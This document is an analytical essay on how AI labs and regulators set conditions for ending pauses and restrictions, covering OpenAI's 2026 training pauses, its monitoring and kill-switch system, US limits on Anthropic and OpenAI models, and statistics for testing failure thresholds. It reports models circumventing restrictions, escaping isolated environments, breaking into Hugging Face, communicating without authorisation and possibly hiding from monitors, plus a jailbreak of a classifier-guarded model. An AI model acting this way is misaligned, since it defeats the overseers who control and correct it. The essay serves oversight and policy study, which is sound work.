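In an early case, OpenAI reported in July that a model that could work on its own for long periods often kept looking for ways around restrictions, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. The company suspended employees' access to the model and later restored some access under new controls. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. It had also loosened the controls, which it had deliberately made too strict at first, to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI argued that restoring access in stages had let it find and fix gaps before more people used the model.

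As with the invented company's approval rule, a clean record under the controls is weak evidence of what the model would do without them. OpenAI also decides by itself which circumventions count as serious.

The next pauses were much wider. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the response. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

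Over the following weeks, OpenAI wrote stricter requirements for these workloads. For example, untrusted code had to run in stronger isolation, and a single compromised service was not supposed to give a model internet access. Workloads that didn't meet the requirements had to wait until staff moved them to upgraded environments.

These requirements are the closest thing to an exit criterion that OpenAI published about its summer pauses, because an engineer can check whether a workload meets them. They also give a research team that wants to resume its work a reason to finish the upgrade, since arguing for a looser standard would help it only a little, and no more than any other team. But OpenAI wrote the requirements after the pause had begun. They also don't specify how strong an attack the required protections must withstand.

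OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This order probably shortens the pause, because ending it depends on research that a complete halt would also stop.

The company also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It announced this in the same August post, apparently after the two weeks were over, so outsiders had no exit condition to hold it to. OpenAI listed what it did during the pause, including red-teaming its research environments and extending its monitoring, but gave no results. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI chose two weeks in advance, which would make it a sunset date, or whether the work just took that long.

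### Why the largest run restarted

OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. On 18 August, it gave its condition for restarting as more evidence of alignment, which it was seeking through smaller-scale training and evaluations. It was also using these to validate its safeguards. OpenAI repeated the condition in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, then restarted the run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it said it had done so "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place".

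The August condition was about the models' behaviour, while the September explanation is mostly about protections. OpenAI wrote that it had held the run back while it set stricter requirements for the safety and security of the training environment. A more secure environment limits the damage a misaligned model can do, but it is not evidence that the model is aligned.

The new "safety requirements" may have included stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, which OpenAI had said in August that it now required throughout training. *Path to Astra* also reports encouraging alignment tests of Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release, but the restarted run was apparently meant for later versions. The post gives no findings from the smaller-scale experiments and doesn't say what result would have kept the run on hold.

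OpenAI could have made the August condition measurable with a test it had built by 1 September. The test, which drew on the Hugging Face incident, gave models very hard tasks and measured how often they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. An exit criterion could have set the highest acceptable attack rate for models from the smaller runs and the number of tests required.

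A good test result from before a large training run could stop being valid during the run. When OpenAI investigated the July incident, it found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during one training run. A criterion for starting a large run therefore needs a trigger for reimposing the pause mid-run. OpenAI has a rough version of this, in which staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't quickly dismiss a top-priority alert about it.

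### The September pause

OpenAI stopped frontier training again on 20 September, after a model in training used a configuration error to get outside its closed environment. OpenAI gave the date in a statement on X on 23 October, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the breach to 2 September, probably a typo for 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which fits a start on 20 September and a restart on 1 October, whereas a pause starting on 2 September would have lasted 29 days.

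The pause covered evaluation as well as training. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its research environments, using the models it considered most capable in cybersecurity. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, which gives some measure of their effort.

The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. The company said the agents had found no way to get online that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This doesn't rule out a route that was difficult to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would have detected.

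Counting the monitors as part of the defence is reasonable because OpenAI can stop a run once it knows something is wrong, but the result then depends on how often the monitors miss an attempt. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI says the monitors currently catch every attempt to bypass security, but warns that more powerful future models may find weaknesses nobody knows about. OpenAI can calculate a catch rate for its own red team's attacks because it knows what the agents tried, but it has no list of what a model tried during ordinary training.

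A system's safety is hard to judge from the number of flaws found, because a large number could mean that the search was thorough or that the system was weak. Better evidence for restarting would be that the agents attacked the repaired system again, with at least as much effort, and found nothing serious. OpenAI didn't say in its statement on X whether it ran a second round like this before 1 October.

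Outsiders can confirm part of the account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. It also reports that after OpenAI disclosed the flaw, Brotli's maintainers released updated versions and published a record of it. This is good evidence that the red team could find real flaws, but it doesn't show how many it missed.

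In late September, a few days before the restart, OpenAI published the guidelines for RL training discussed in the previous section, which suggested what kind of evidence it would use. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend using saved versions of models still in training to repeatedly attack the isolated environments and surrounding infrastructure, then closing any gaps. They also recommend keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can edit, which would let an auditor check a restart decision months later.

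OpenAI has since reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming. It has also made large-scale red-teaming part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can go ahead. If OpenAI pauses again, it will therefore already know one type of evidence it can use to end the pause, but it still has to specify how much red-teaming is enough and which findings would block a restart.

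### The ban on live internet access

When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it kept its most capable models off the live internet. OpenAI said on X that the closed environment the model escaped on 20 September was part of the same policy, although some press coverage presented the ban as a new measure that followed the pause. The company had already begun replacing the live internet in training with what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages on which models can practise browsing, searching and using applications. The September breach was therefore a failure of the existing ban, and OpenAI paused training until it had made the ban harder to get round.

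Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's ban on internet access will last until the company feels its safeguards are adequate. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* quotes OpenAI's condition that improvements must "justify broader internet access", but adds that the company didn't describe those improvements. The word "broader" suggests that OpenAI might relax the ban in steps, perhaps by allowing access to a short list of websites first.

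OpenAI bases the ban on alignment research, monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure, but has published no threshold for any of them. For monitoring, it could use the share of planted violations caught, as suggested earlier. For alignment, it could measure how often a model tries to leave its environment when given an opportunity.

Internet security is harder to measure because it depends on systems that other people own and repair, and because each new generation of models may find flaws that the last one couldn't. OpenAI could have its strongest model attack copies of common web software and count the serious new flaws it finds. A rising count would mean that this part of the condition was further from being met, even if the software hadn't changed.

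The three grounds also interact, so separate thresholds might be the wrong approach. Serious harm requires a model to attempt something unauthorised, the monitors to miss it, and the target to be vulnerable. With invented figures, if a model makes such an attempt in 1 run in 1,000, the monitors miss 5% of attempts and 20% of unnoticed attempts succeed, the rate of successful, undetected attacks is

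0.001 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.00001, or 1 run in 100,000.

A tenfold improvement in any of the three factors would reduce the rate tenfold, so OpenAI could lift the ban if alignment and monitoring improved enough, even if the internet became no safer. But this calculation can mislead because one change can worsen several factors at once. For example, a model with stronger cyber skills may be better at both hiding from monitors and breaking into the target.

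The ban applies to a stage of a model's development, so it can end for an individual model without OpenAI lifting it. IT之家 reports that once a model moves to internal deployment, employees can give it wider access to the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages. OpenAI requires a safety review before that move, so passing the review is in effect each model's exit criterion.

The pressure to lift the ban on live internet access is weaker than the pressure to end the pauses was. OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had been very costly and had delayed frontier research, but it considers live internet access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. A restriction that causes little disruption can stay in place for years because nobody has a strong reason to review it. The ban is also incomplete because, according to TechCentral.ie, some monitoring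 and testing still needs outside connections.

Anthropic recently took a similar step, disabling live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie. The Hugging Face break-in also began during an evaluation, in which OpenAI deliberately ran its models without the safeguards in customers' versions.

### Operating figures that could become criteria

In August, October and November, OpenAI published figures on how quickly it can detect and stop a misbehaving model. The next table adds an outside estimate of how much activity the monitoring could cover.

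| Quantity | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| From a concern surfacing in the monitoring system to an alert | 30 minutes | Target, August |
| From a top-priority alert to a pause, unless staff establish a false alarm | 30 minutes | Rule for staff, August |
| From a breach to an alert | Within 15 minutes | One incident, September |
| From that alert to the start of human review | 3 minutes | The same incident |
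| From an instruction to stop a job to no further model output | At most 35 seconds | OpenAI's stated maximum, November |
| Internal agent traffic eligible for monitoring | About 75% to 94% | Outside estimate of the system as of 21 July |
| Computing power needed for monitoring | About 20% of the inference compute monitored | OpenAI's estimate, August |

If each step took as long as the August rules and the November maximum allow, a model could continue for about an hour after the monitoring system first registered a concern. The total delay could be longer, because the August target excludes the time between the model's first unauthorised action and the concern surfacing.

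The response on 20 September was much faster. According to OpenAI figures reported in the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the breach was flagged within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This single incident shows that a quick response is possible, but not how long a typical one takes.

OpenAI also tested its upgraded monitors on a simulation of the July incident. The monitors could have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The test probably overstates how well the monitors work because, as OpenAI wrote in August, it had used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve their detection of the behaviour involved. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitors' designers hadn't seen.

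A fast alert would also not have been enough in the spring. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet without permission, and OpenAI now accepts that early signals like this should have led to an earlier response. A criterion should therefore measure the whole time from the first unauthorised action until the model stops, including the time people take to pass on the warning.

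The last step now depends on a system called Control Room, described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once someone or something orders a stop, Control Room refuses the job's further requests for output. This can take up to 35 seconds because OpenAI temporarily stores authorisations to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output.

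Outsiders can't yet judge how well this works. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has released no independent test results, no count of the jobs it has stopped and no figure for false alarms. The false-alarm figure would be especially useful because a monitor can catch every violation by flagging almost everything, and staff who get too many false alarms tend to ignore them.

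The share of activity monitored affects every other figure. The 75% to 94% estimate comes from CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* and covers internal agents running on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. By late October, according to The Tribune, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and every RL run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. In November, OpenAI said it monitored all internal deployments that use tools. The outside estimate predates these descriptions of coverage, which are OpenAI's own.

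The invented company shows why the gap between 75% and 94% coverage matters. Suppose its monitors find unauthorised actions in 0.08% of the tasks they cover, below the 0.1% threshold for dropping human approval, and the rate in unmonitored tasks is 0.4%. The overall rate would be 0.16% with 75% coverage, well above the threshold, and just under 0.1% with 94% coverage.

Monitoring also has a running cost that will tempt companies to cut it. A developer that restarts training because its monitoring is good should therefore treat losing that monitoring as a reason to stop again. Control Room follows the same principle, refusing all requests when it is unavailable.

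### Who approved the restarts and what outsiders could check

*Path to Astra* doesn't name the person or body that approved the restart of the large run. Two days before it, OpenAI had promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve its restart, which suggests the existing rules weren't clear enough. In November OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage may be reviewed with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The phrase "may be" leaves open whether a restart needs either body's agreement.

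OpenAI wants monitoring systems to eventually shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. This would make stopping easier than restarting, which is sensible because a mistaken shutdown usually does less harm than letting an escaped model continue.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, announced that they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). The announcement came three weeks after training resumed, but the review had run from 21 July to 11 August and examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it didn't cover the changes on which OpenAI based either the August or the October restart. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't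 verified this.

The public saw only part of the review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The two groups had agreed not to disclose on their own any material OpenAI removed, though they expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each organisation can check OpenAI's account of what happened to it against its own records, but cannot judge from those records whether OpenAI's training environment was secure enough to restart.

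METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for a review that took three weeks, nearly twice as long as the September pause. A company whose exit criterion includes outside approval would need to accept a longer pause or have evaluators already working inside the company, with access to its systems, when the pause begins.

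## How governments have ended temporary AI restrictions

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models for 18 days, then lifted the restriction without having said publicly what would end it. OpenAI's summer pauses similarly lacked public exit criteria, but OpenAI could decide for itself when to restart. A company under a government order has to satisfy the government, so it needs a written exit criterion more.

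### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

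A jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, reportedly triggered the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

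Anthropic disputed that the finding showed any added danger. It says that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, closing the gap in Fable 5's safeguards would do little to protect anyone, because an attacker could use another model. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed the company had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously.

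The June order gave Anthropic little idea of how to get the restriction lifted. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the order as saying the licence requirement applied "until further notice". Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Lutnick named this general danger but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic could fix the jailbreak it had been shown, but it couldn't know whether that would be enough to end the restriction.

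On 18 June, four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the missing information: the specific criteria for rescinding the licence requirement, the timeline, and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, which was the point Anthropic disputed, and requested an answer by 26 June.

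On that day Lutnick eased the restriction, letting a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes "intense, daily talks" between the government and the company before the change. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Fable 5 stayed restricted, even though it was the better protected of the two. This makes sense if the government was relying on its list of users rather than on the model's filters, since a short list works only for a model that few people need. Access then depended on being on the list, which Lutnick reserved the right to change at any time.

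The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as basing the decision on an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, but adds that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, lists three commitments by Anthropic:

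- to detect and address security risks in the models proactively;
- to work diligently with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models; and
- to inform the government of any malicious activity.

These are promises about conduct, and "diligently" would be hard to check. The technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But CAISI's verdict, as Anthropic reports it, covered both the old and new safeguards, so it can't explain why the department restricted the models on 12 June and released them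 on 30 June.

The 99% figure could have served as part of an exit criterion, had the department named a required rate in advance and said who would test it. A criterion would also need to cover more than one technique, because a classifier trained on a reported jailbreak may miss the next one. And a small failure rate matters more when an attacker can keep trying. If 1% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

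1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In this case the consequences may be slight, since Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so a criterion should limit wrongly refused requests too, just as it should limit false alarms from monitors.

None of the letters, as reported in the press, contains an exit criterion. The last one has a clause that lets the department reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. The first ground covers almost anything, so Anthropic couldn't use the clause to predict when the government would act again.

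Some limits remained after the order ended. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Mythos 5 was still available only to selected US organisations. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about restoring it to the wider group of Glasswing partners, including those abroad. A foreign partner that had used Mythos 5 on 10 June could therefore still be waiting for access in July, even though no licence requirement prevented it. No one had published a condition for restoring that access.

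Kessler told Congress that orders of this kind don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. One department could therefore impose and lift the restrictions within days, and fewer officials had to be convinced that the models were dangerous or, later, that they had become safe.

Two later proposals could make the next restriction more predictable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that the department could identify the technical features that worry it and publish them in its export control list, so that every developer would know the thresholds. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, proposes to score each jailbreak on four questions:

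1. How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
2. For how many different offensive tasks does it work?
3. How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
4. How easily can somebody find or obtain it?

A government could end a restriction once independent testers found no remaining jailbreak above a stated score. To answer the first question, the two sides would also have had to settle their dispute about weaker models. But Anthropic's outline gives no score at which a government should step in, and the companies drafting it would be subject to the result.

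### The limit on GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day the department eased the Mythos 5 restriction, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol is the strongest, only to a small group of partners. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the government had asked for this limit. OpenAI accepted it as a short-term step and expected a wider release "in the coming weeks", but did not name a result that would end the limit.

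OpenAI was formally free to refuse, because the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June created a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. But after the Anthropic order, refusing was obviously risky. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the executive order's pathway.

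The limit ended after 13 days, on 9 July. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, citing Axios, says that the administration gave permission after CAISI ran additional tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, describes Sol's family as the first US frontier model cleared through a government access process, but Mint's *OpenAI set for broad GPT-5.6 rollout after US govt nod* notes that officials were still deciding case by case, without a fixed framework.

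Testing seems to have played a larger part here than in the Anthropic case, but press accounts of the approval include neither the results nor the score needed to pass. Tests work as an exit criterion only if a bad enough result would keep the restriction in place, and outsiders can't tell whether any result would have done so here.

OpenAI had already published evidence that the government could have used to set a pass mark. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't produce a complete working exploit on its own under the test conditions. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. This evidence was available when the limit began on 26 June, so either the government found it insufficient or the limit had another purpose, such as giving selected defenders a head start.

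### Regulators that listed conditions

Other regulators have told companies more about what they wanted. The lengths below run from the regulator's order to the return of the service.

| Restriction | Length | What the regulator asked for | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, from 30 March 2023 | 29 days | Privacy notices, ways to object, an age gate and other changes | Protections installed |
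| Cruise's driverless cars in California, from 24 October 2023 | Never lifted | Steps given to the company, completed to the regulator's satisfaction | Not clear from the public statement |
| Grok in Indonesia, from 10 January 2026 | 22 days | Protection against sexual deepfakes | Protections promised |
| Grok in Malaysia, from 11 January 2026 | 12 days | Effective safeguards against such images | Protections installed |

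**ChatGPT in Italy.** Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The Garante's first order described the problems, including the lack of a clear legal basis for training on personal data and the lack of a check on users' ages. On 11 April, 12 days later, the Garante issued a second order that listed the remedies and set a deadline of 30 April for most of them. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, let people object to that use and have false information about them corrected or deleted, and ask users in Italy to confirm their age.

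An official could check each of these conditions by visiting the website, but none required OpenAI to show a better result for users. A 12-year-old could lie to get through an age gate that worked as ordered, and the Garante didn't ask what share of children did so. According to the Garante's statement of 28 April, when the service returned, OpenAI had said it couldn't yet correct inaccurate statements about people, so it offered deletion. The Garante accepted this without a measurement of how often ChatGPT made false statements.

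Some remedies were due only after the service came back. OpenAI had until 31 May to submit a plan for stronger age verification and until 30 September to put it in place. These later deadlines shortened the restriction but left the authority with less leverage over the remaining work, since enforcing them would have meant blocking a popular service again.

A checklist suits a case like this better than it suits a dangerous capability. Data protection law requires a company to inform people and let them object, so publishing the notice and building the objection form ends that part of the breach. But the age gate is meant to keep children out, and only measurement could show whether it does.

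In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test without a driver, mainly on the grounds that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

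The department said in its 24 October statement that a suspension has no set length. It had given Cruise the steps for applying to have its permits reinstated, and wouldn't approve an application until Cruise had completed them to the department's satisfaction. The statement didn't list the steps, so the public couldn't tell whether they included any measure of how the cars performed. A crash rate would have been the obvious measure, but serious crashes are so rare that proving a low rate takes a great deal of driving.

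The two reasons for the suspension also called for different conditions for lifting it. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a crash. Engineers could test that change, but no software test could show that the company would be candid with its regulator after the next accident.

During the suspension, Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver on board. This was sensible because the company could still gather evidence about its cars while a person stood ready to prevent harm. But General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits, so the suspension ended without anyone deciding whether the cars had become safe enough.

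**Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia.** In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on the social network X, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission had already sent two notices, and objected that the companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting images after they appeared. It said it would keep the block until effective safeguards were in place, and restored access on 23 January after X confirmed that it had added protections.

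On 1 February, Indonesia's communications ministry lifted its block on Grok after X sent a letter setting out the steps it was taking. The ministry called the restoration conditional and said it would block Grok again if it found further violations, but did not specify how many would trigger a new block.

The word "effective" in Malaysia's condition implies a result that would have been easy to measure. An official could submit a fixed set of photographs and requests and count how many produced a sexual image of a real person. Reuters reporters ran a similar test using photographs of themselves and one another. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%). In late January, after Malaysia had lifted its block, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). Regulators would probably not accept even the lower rate as a threshold. However, the reporters worked in the United States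 and Britain, and Grok's protections varied by country, so their results don't show what users in Malaysia could do.

### The Digital Omnibus, a postponement of safeguards

The European Union faced the same choice between a date and a condition, but for when safeguards would start rather than end. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. These systems include AI for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. The requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for the products, but the technical standards setting out how companies could comply were late.

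In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, that the duties begin after it decided that standards or other adequate support for compliance were available. They would begin six months after that decision for the listed uses and twelve months after it for the products. Without a decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. The European Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and kept these fixed dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

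The case for waiting until standards are ready is that companies would then know how to comply. The Act requires, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard turns that into tests an engineer can run. A company that has to comply before the standard is ready must guess what the authorities will accept and may have to redo the work. Authorities in different countries may also interpret the requirement differently.

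Parliament argued that fixed dates would provide predictability and legal certainty. Under the Commission's version, companies would have had to predict when officials would judge the standards adequate, and might then have had only six months' notice. That judgement would also have been open to pressure. Companies' experts help write the standards, so firms that wanted more time would have had a reason to let the work drag on.

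The choice mattered less than it may appear from this debate, because the condition could only have brought the duties forward. If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 December 2026, the duties for listed uses would have started on 1 June 2027, six months earlier than they will now. If the standards had come too late to bring the start date forward, it would have been the same under both versions. Legislators therefore gave up a chance of earlier protection to make the start date certain.

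Keeping a final date was more important than the choice between the two versions. Regulators need a final date more when they postpone a safeguard until a condition is met than when they restrict a model until it meets one. If the model never meets its condition, the restriction burdens the developer but still protects the public. A safeguard postponed without a final date might never take effect, which would free the developer of the duty and could leave people unprotected indefinitely.

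A legislature can change a date it has fixed in law. The EU's original date of 2 August 2026 was also in law, and companies that spent money to meet it gained little from preparing on time. Some of them may now wait to see whether the EU moves the 2027 date as well. Setting a condition instead of a date would not have removed this problem, since legislators could have changed the condition too.

### What regulators accepted as evidence

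Five of the six restrictions ended with the service restored, but the regulators in those five cases did not publish a measured level of risk that the company had to reach. For ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in both countries, regulators accepted a list of actions taken or promised in place of evidence that risk had fallen. Officials evaluated or tested the Anthropic models and GPT-5.6 but announced only the conclusion, and the reasons published in Anthropic's case were again largely commitments.

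Regulators have good reasons to base exit criteria on actions. They can check a new filter or notice in days, whereas measuring harm takes longer and needs staff who can design a test. A company also has more control over completing a list of actions than over reducing a rate of harm, so it can plan for the restriction to end. But as with any criterion based on installed protections, a company can complete the list without reducing the risk.

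A regulator can reduce this weakness without waiting for a perfect measurement. Malaysia could have kept its list of safeguards and added a test of 1,000 requests with a maximum number of failures. The Commerce Department could have asked CAISI to repeat Amazon's technique and try several new ones against both the old and new classifiers, then published how often the attacks succeeded against each. Publishing these rates needn't reveal how the attacks work.

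These cases can't show which design works better. There are only a handful, chosen because they attracted attention, and they involve different harms, laws and companies. The restrictions with a list of actions as their exit criteria lasted between 12 and 29 days, but they may have been short because the companies wanted their customers back and the changes were small. Cruise's suspension lasted longest, partly because its owner gave up on the business. A fair comparison would need many more restrictions, including obscure ones, and measurements of the harm before each restriction began and after it ended.

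## How much testing shows that a threshold has been met

An agent that takes an unauthorised action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks has about a 61% chance of completing 500 tasks without taking one, so a clean record over 500 tasks is poor evidence that an agent meets the invented company's threshold of 0.1%. An evaluator who wants to rely on a measured rate has to work out in advance how many tasks the record must cover.

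### The bound for a clean record

Suppose an agent fails on a share *p* of tasks and each task is an independent trial. The agent completes one task without a failure with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluator wants the highest failure rate that could still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time, which is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

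Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.001, *n* comes to just over 2,994, so the company needs 2,995 tasks without a failure. There is also a shortcut. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By this "rule of three", 500 clean tasks show only that the failure rate is at most about 0.6%.

If one task fails, the evaluator can still reach the same confidence with a longer test. The chance of at most one failure is the chance of none plus the chance of exactly one, and

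(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

gives about 4,740 tasks for *p* = 0.001.

The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above 0.1% will pass less than 5% of the time. The chance that a passing agent meets the threshold also depends on what share of the agents tested fall short of it. Suppose 90% of the agents that companies submit fail just over 0.1% of the time, and the other 10% fail 0.01% of the time. Then about 38% of the agents that pass will have a failure rate above 0.1%.

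### Good agents that fail the test

Requiring zero failures also rejects many agents that meet the threshold. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the allowed rate, would fail a 2,995-task test about 78% of the time. It is more likely to pass a longer test that allows some failures. Every test in the table gives an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% a 5% chance of passing.

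| Tasks | Failures allowed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.05% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 22% | 55% |
| About 4,740 | 1 | 31% | 75% |
| About 10,510 | 5 | 57% | 98% |
| About 19,450 | 12 | 82% | Over 99.9% |

A company with a good agent should be willing to pay for the longest test, but one that suspects its agent is only just good enough would gain little from any of the tests and would do better to improve the agent.

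The invented criterion makes this problem worse by requiring good results in three monthly tests in a row. If each test requires a clean run of 2,995 tasks, the agent with a rate of 0.05% passes all three about 1% of the time. The company would keep its approval rule almost indefinitely, even though the agent comfortably meets the threshold. It could avoid this by requiring 95% confidence from the three months combined and using each month's result only to check that the rate isn't rising.

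### Taking the test more than once

An agent exactly at the threshold passes once in 20 tries. If the company may take the test five times and needs only one pass, its chance of passing is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

A company can reach this figure honestly by making a small change after each failure and trying again. If none of the changes helps, the fifth attempt has the same chance of passing as the first.

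The simplest correction is to fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the 5% equally among them. With five attempts, each gets 1% and requires 4,603 clean tasks instead of 2,995. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the evaluator can give the first attempt 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and keep halving, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt requires 3,688 clean tasks, and each further attempt requires about 693 more than the one before, which also discourages a company from submitting an agent it expects to fail.

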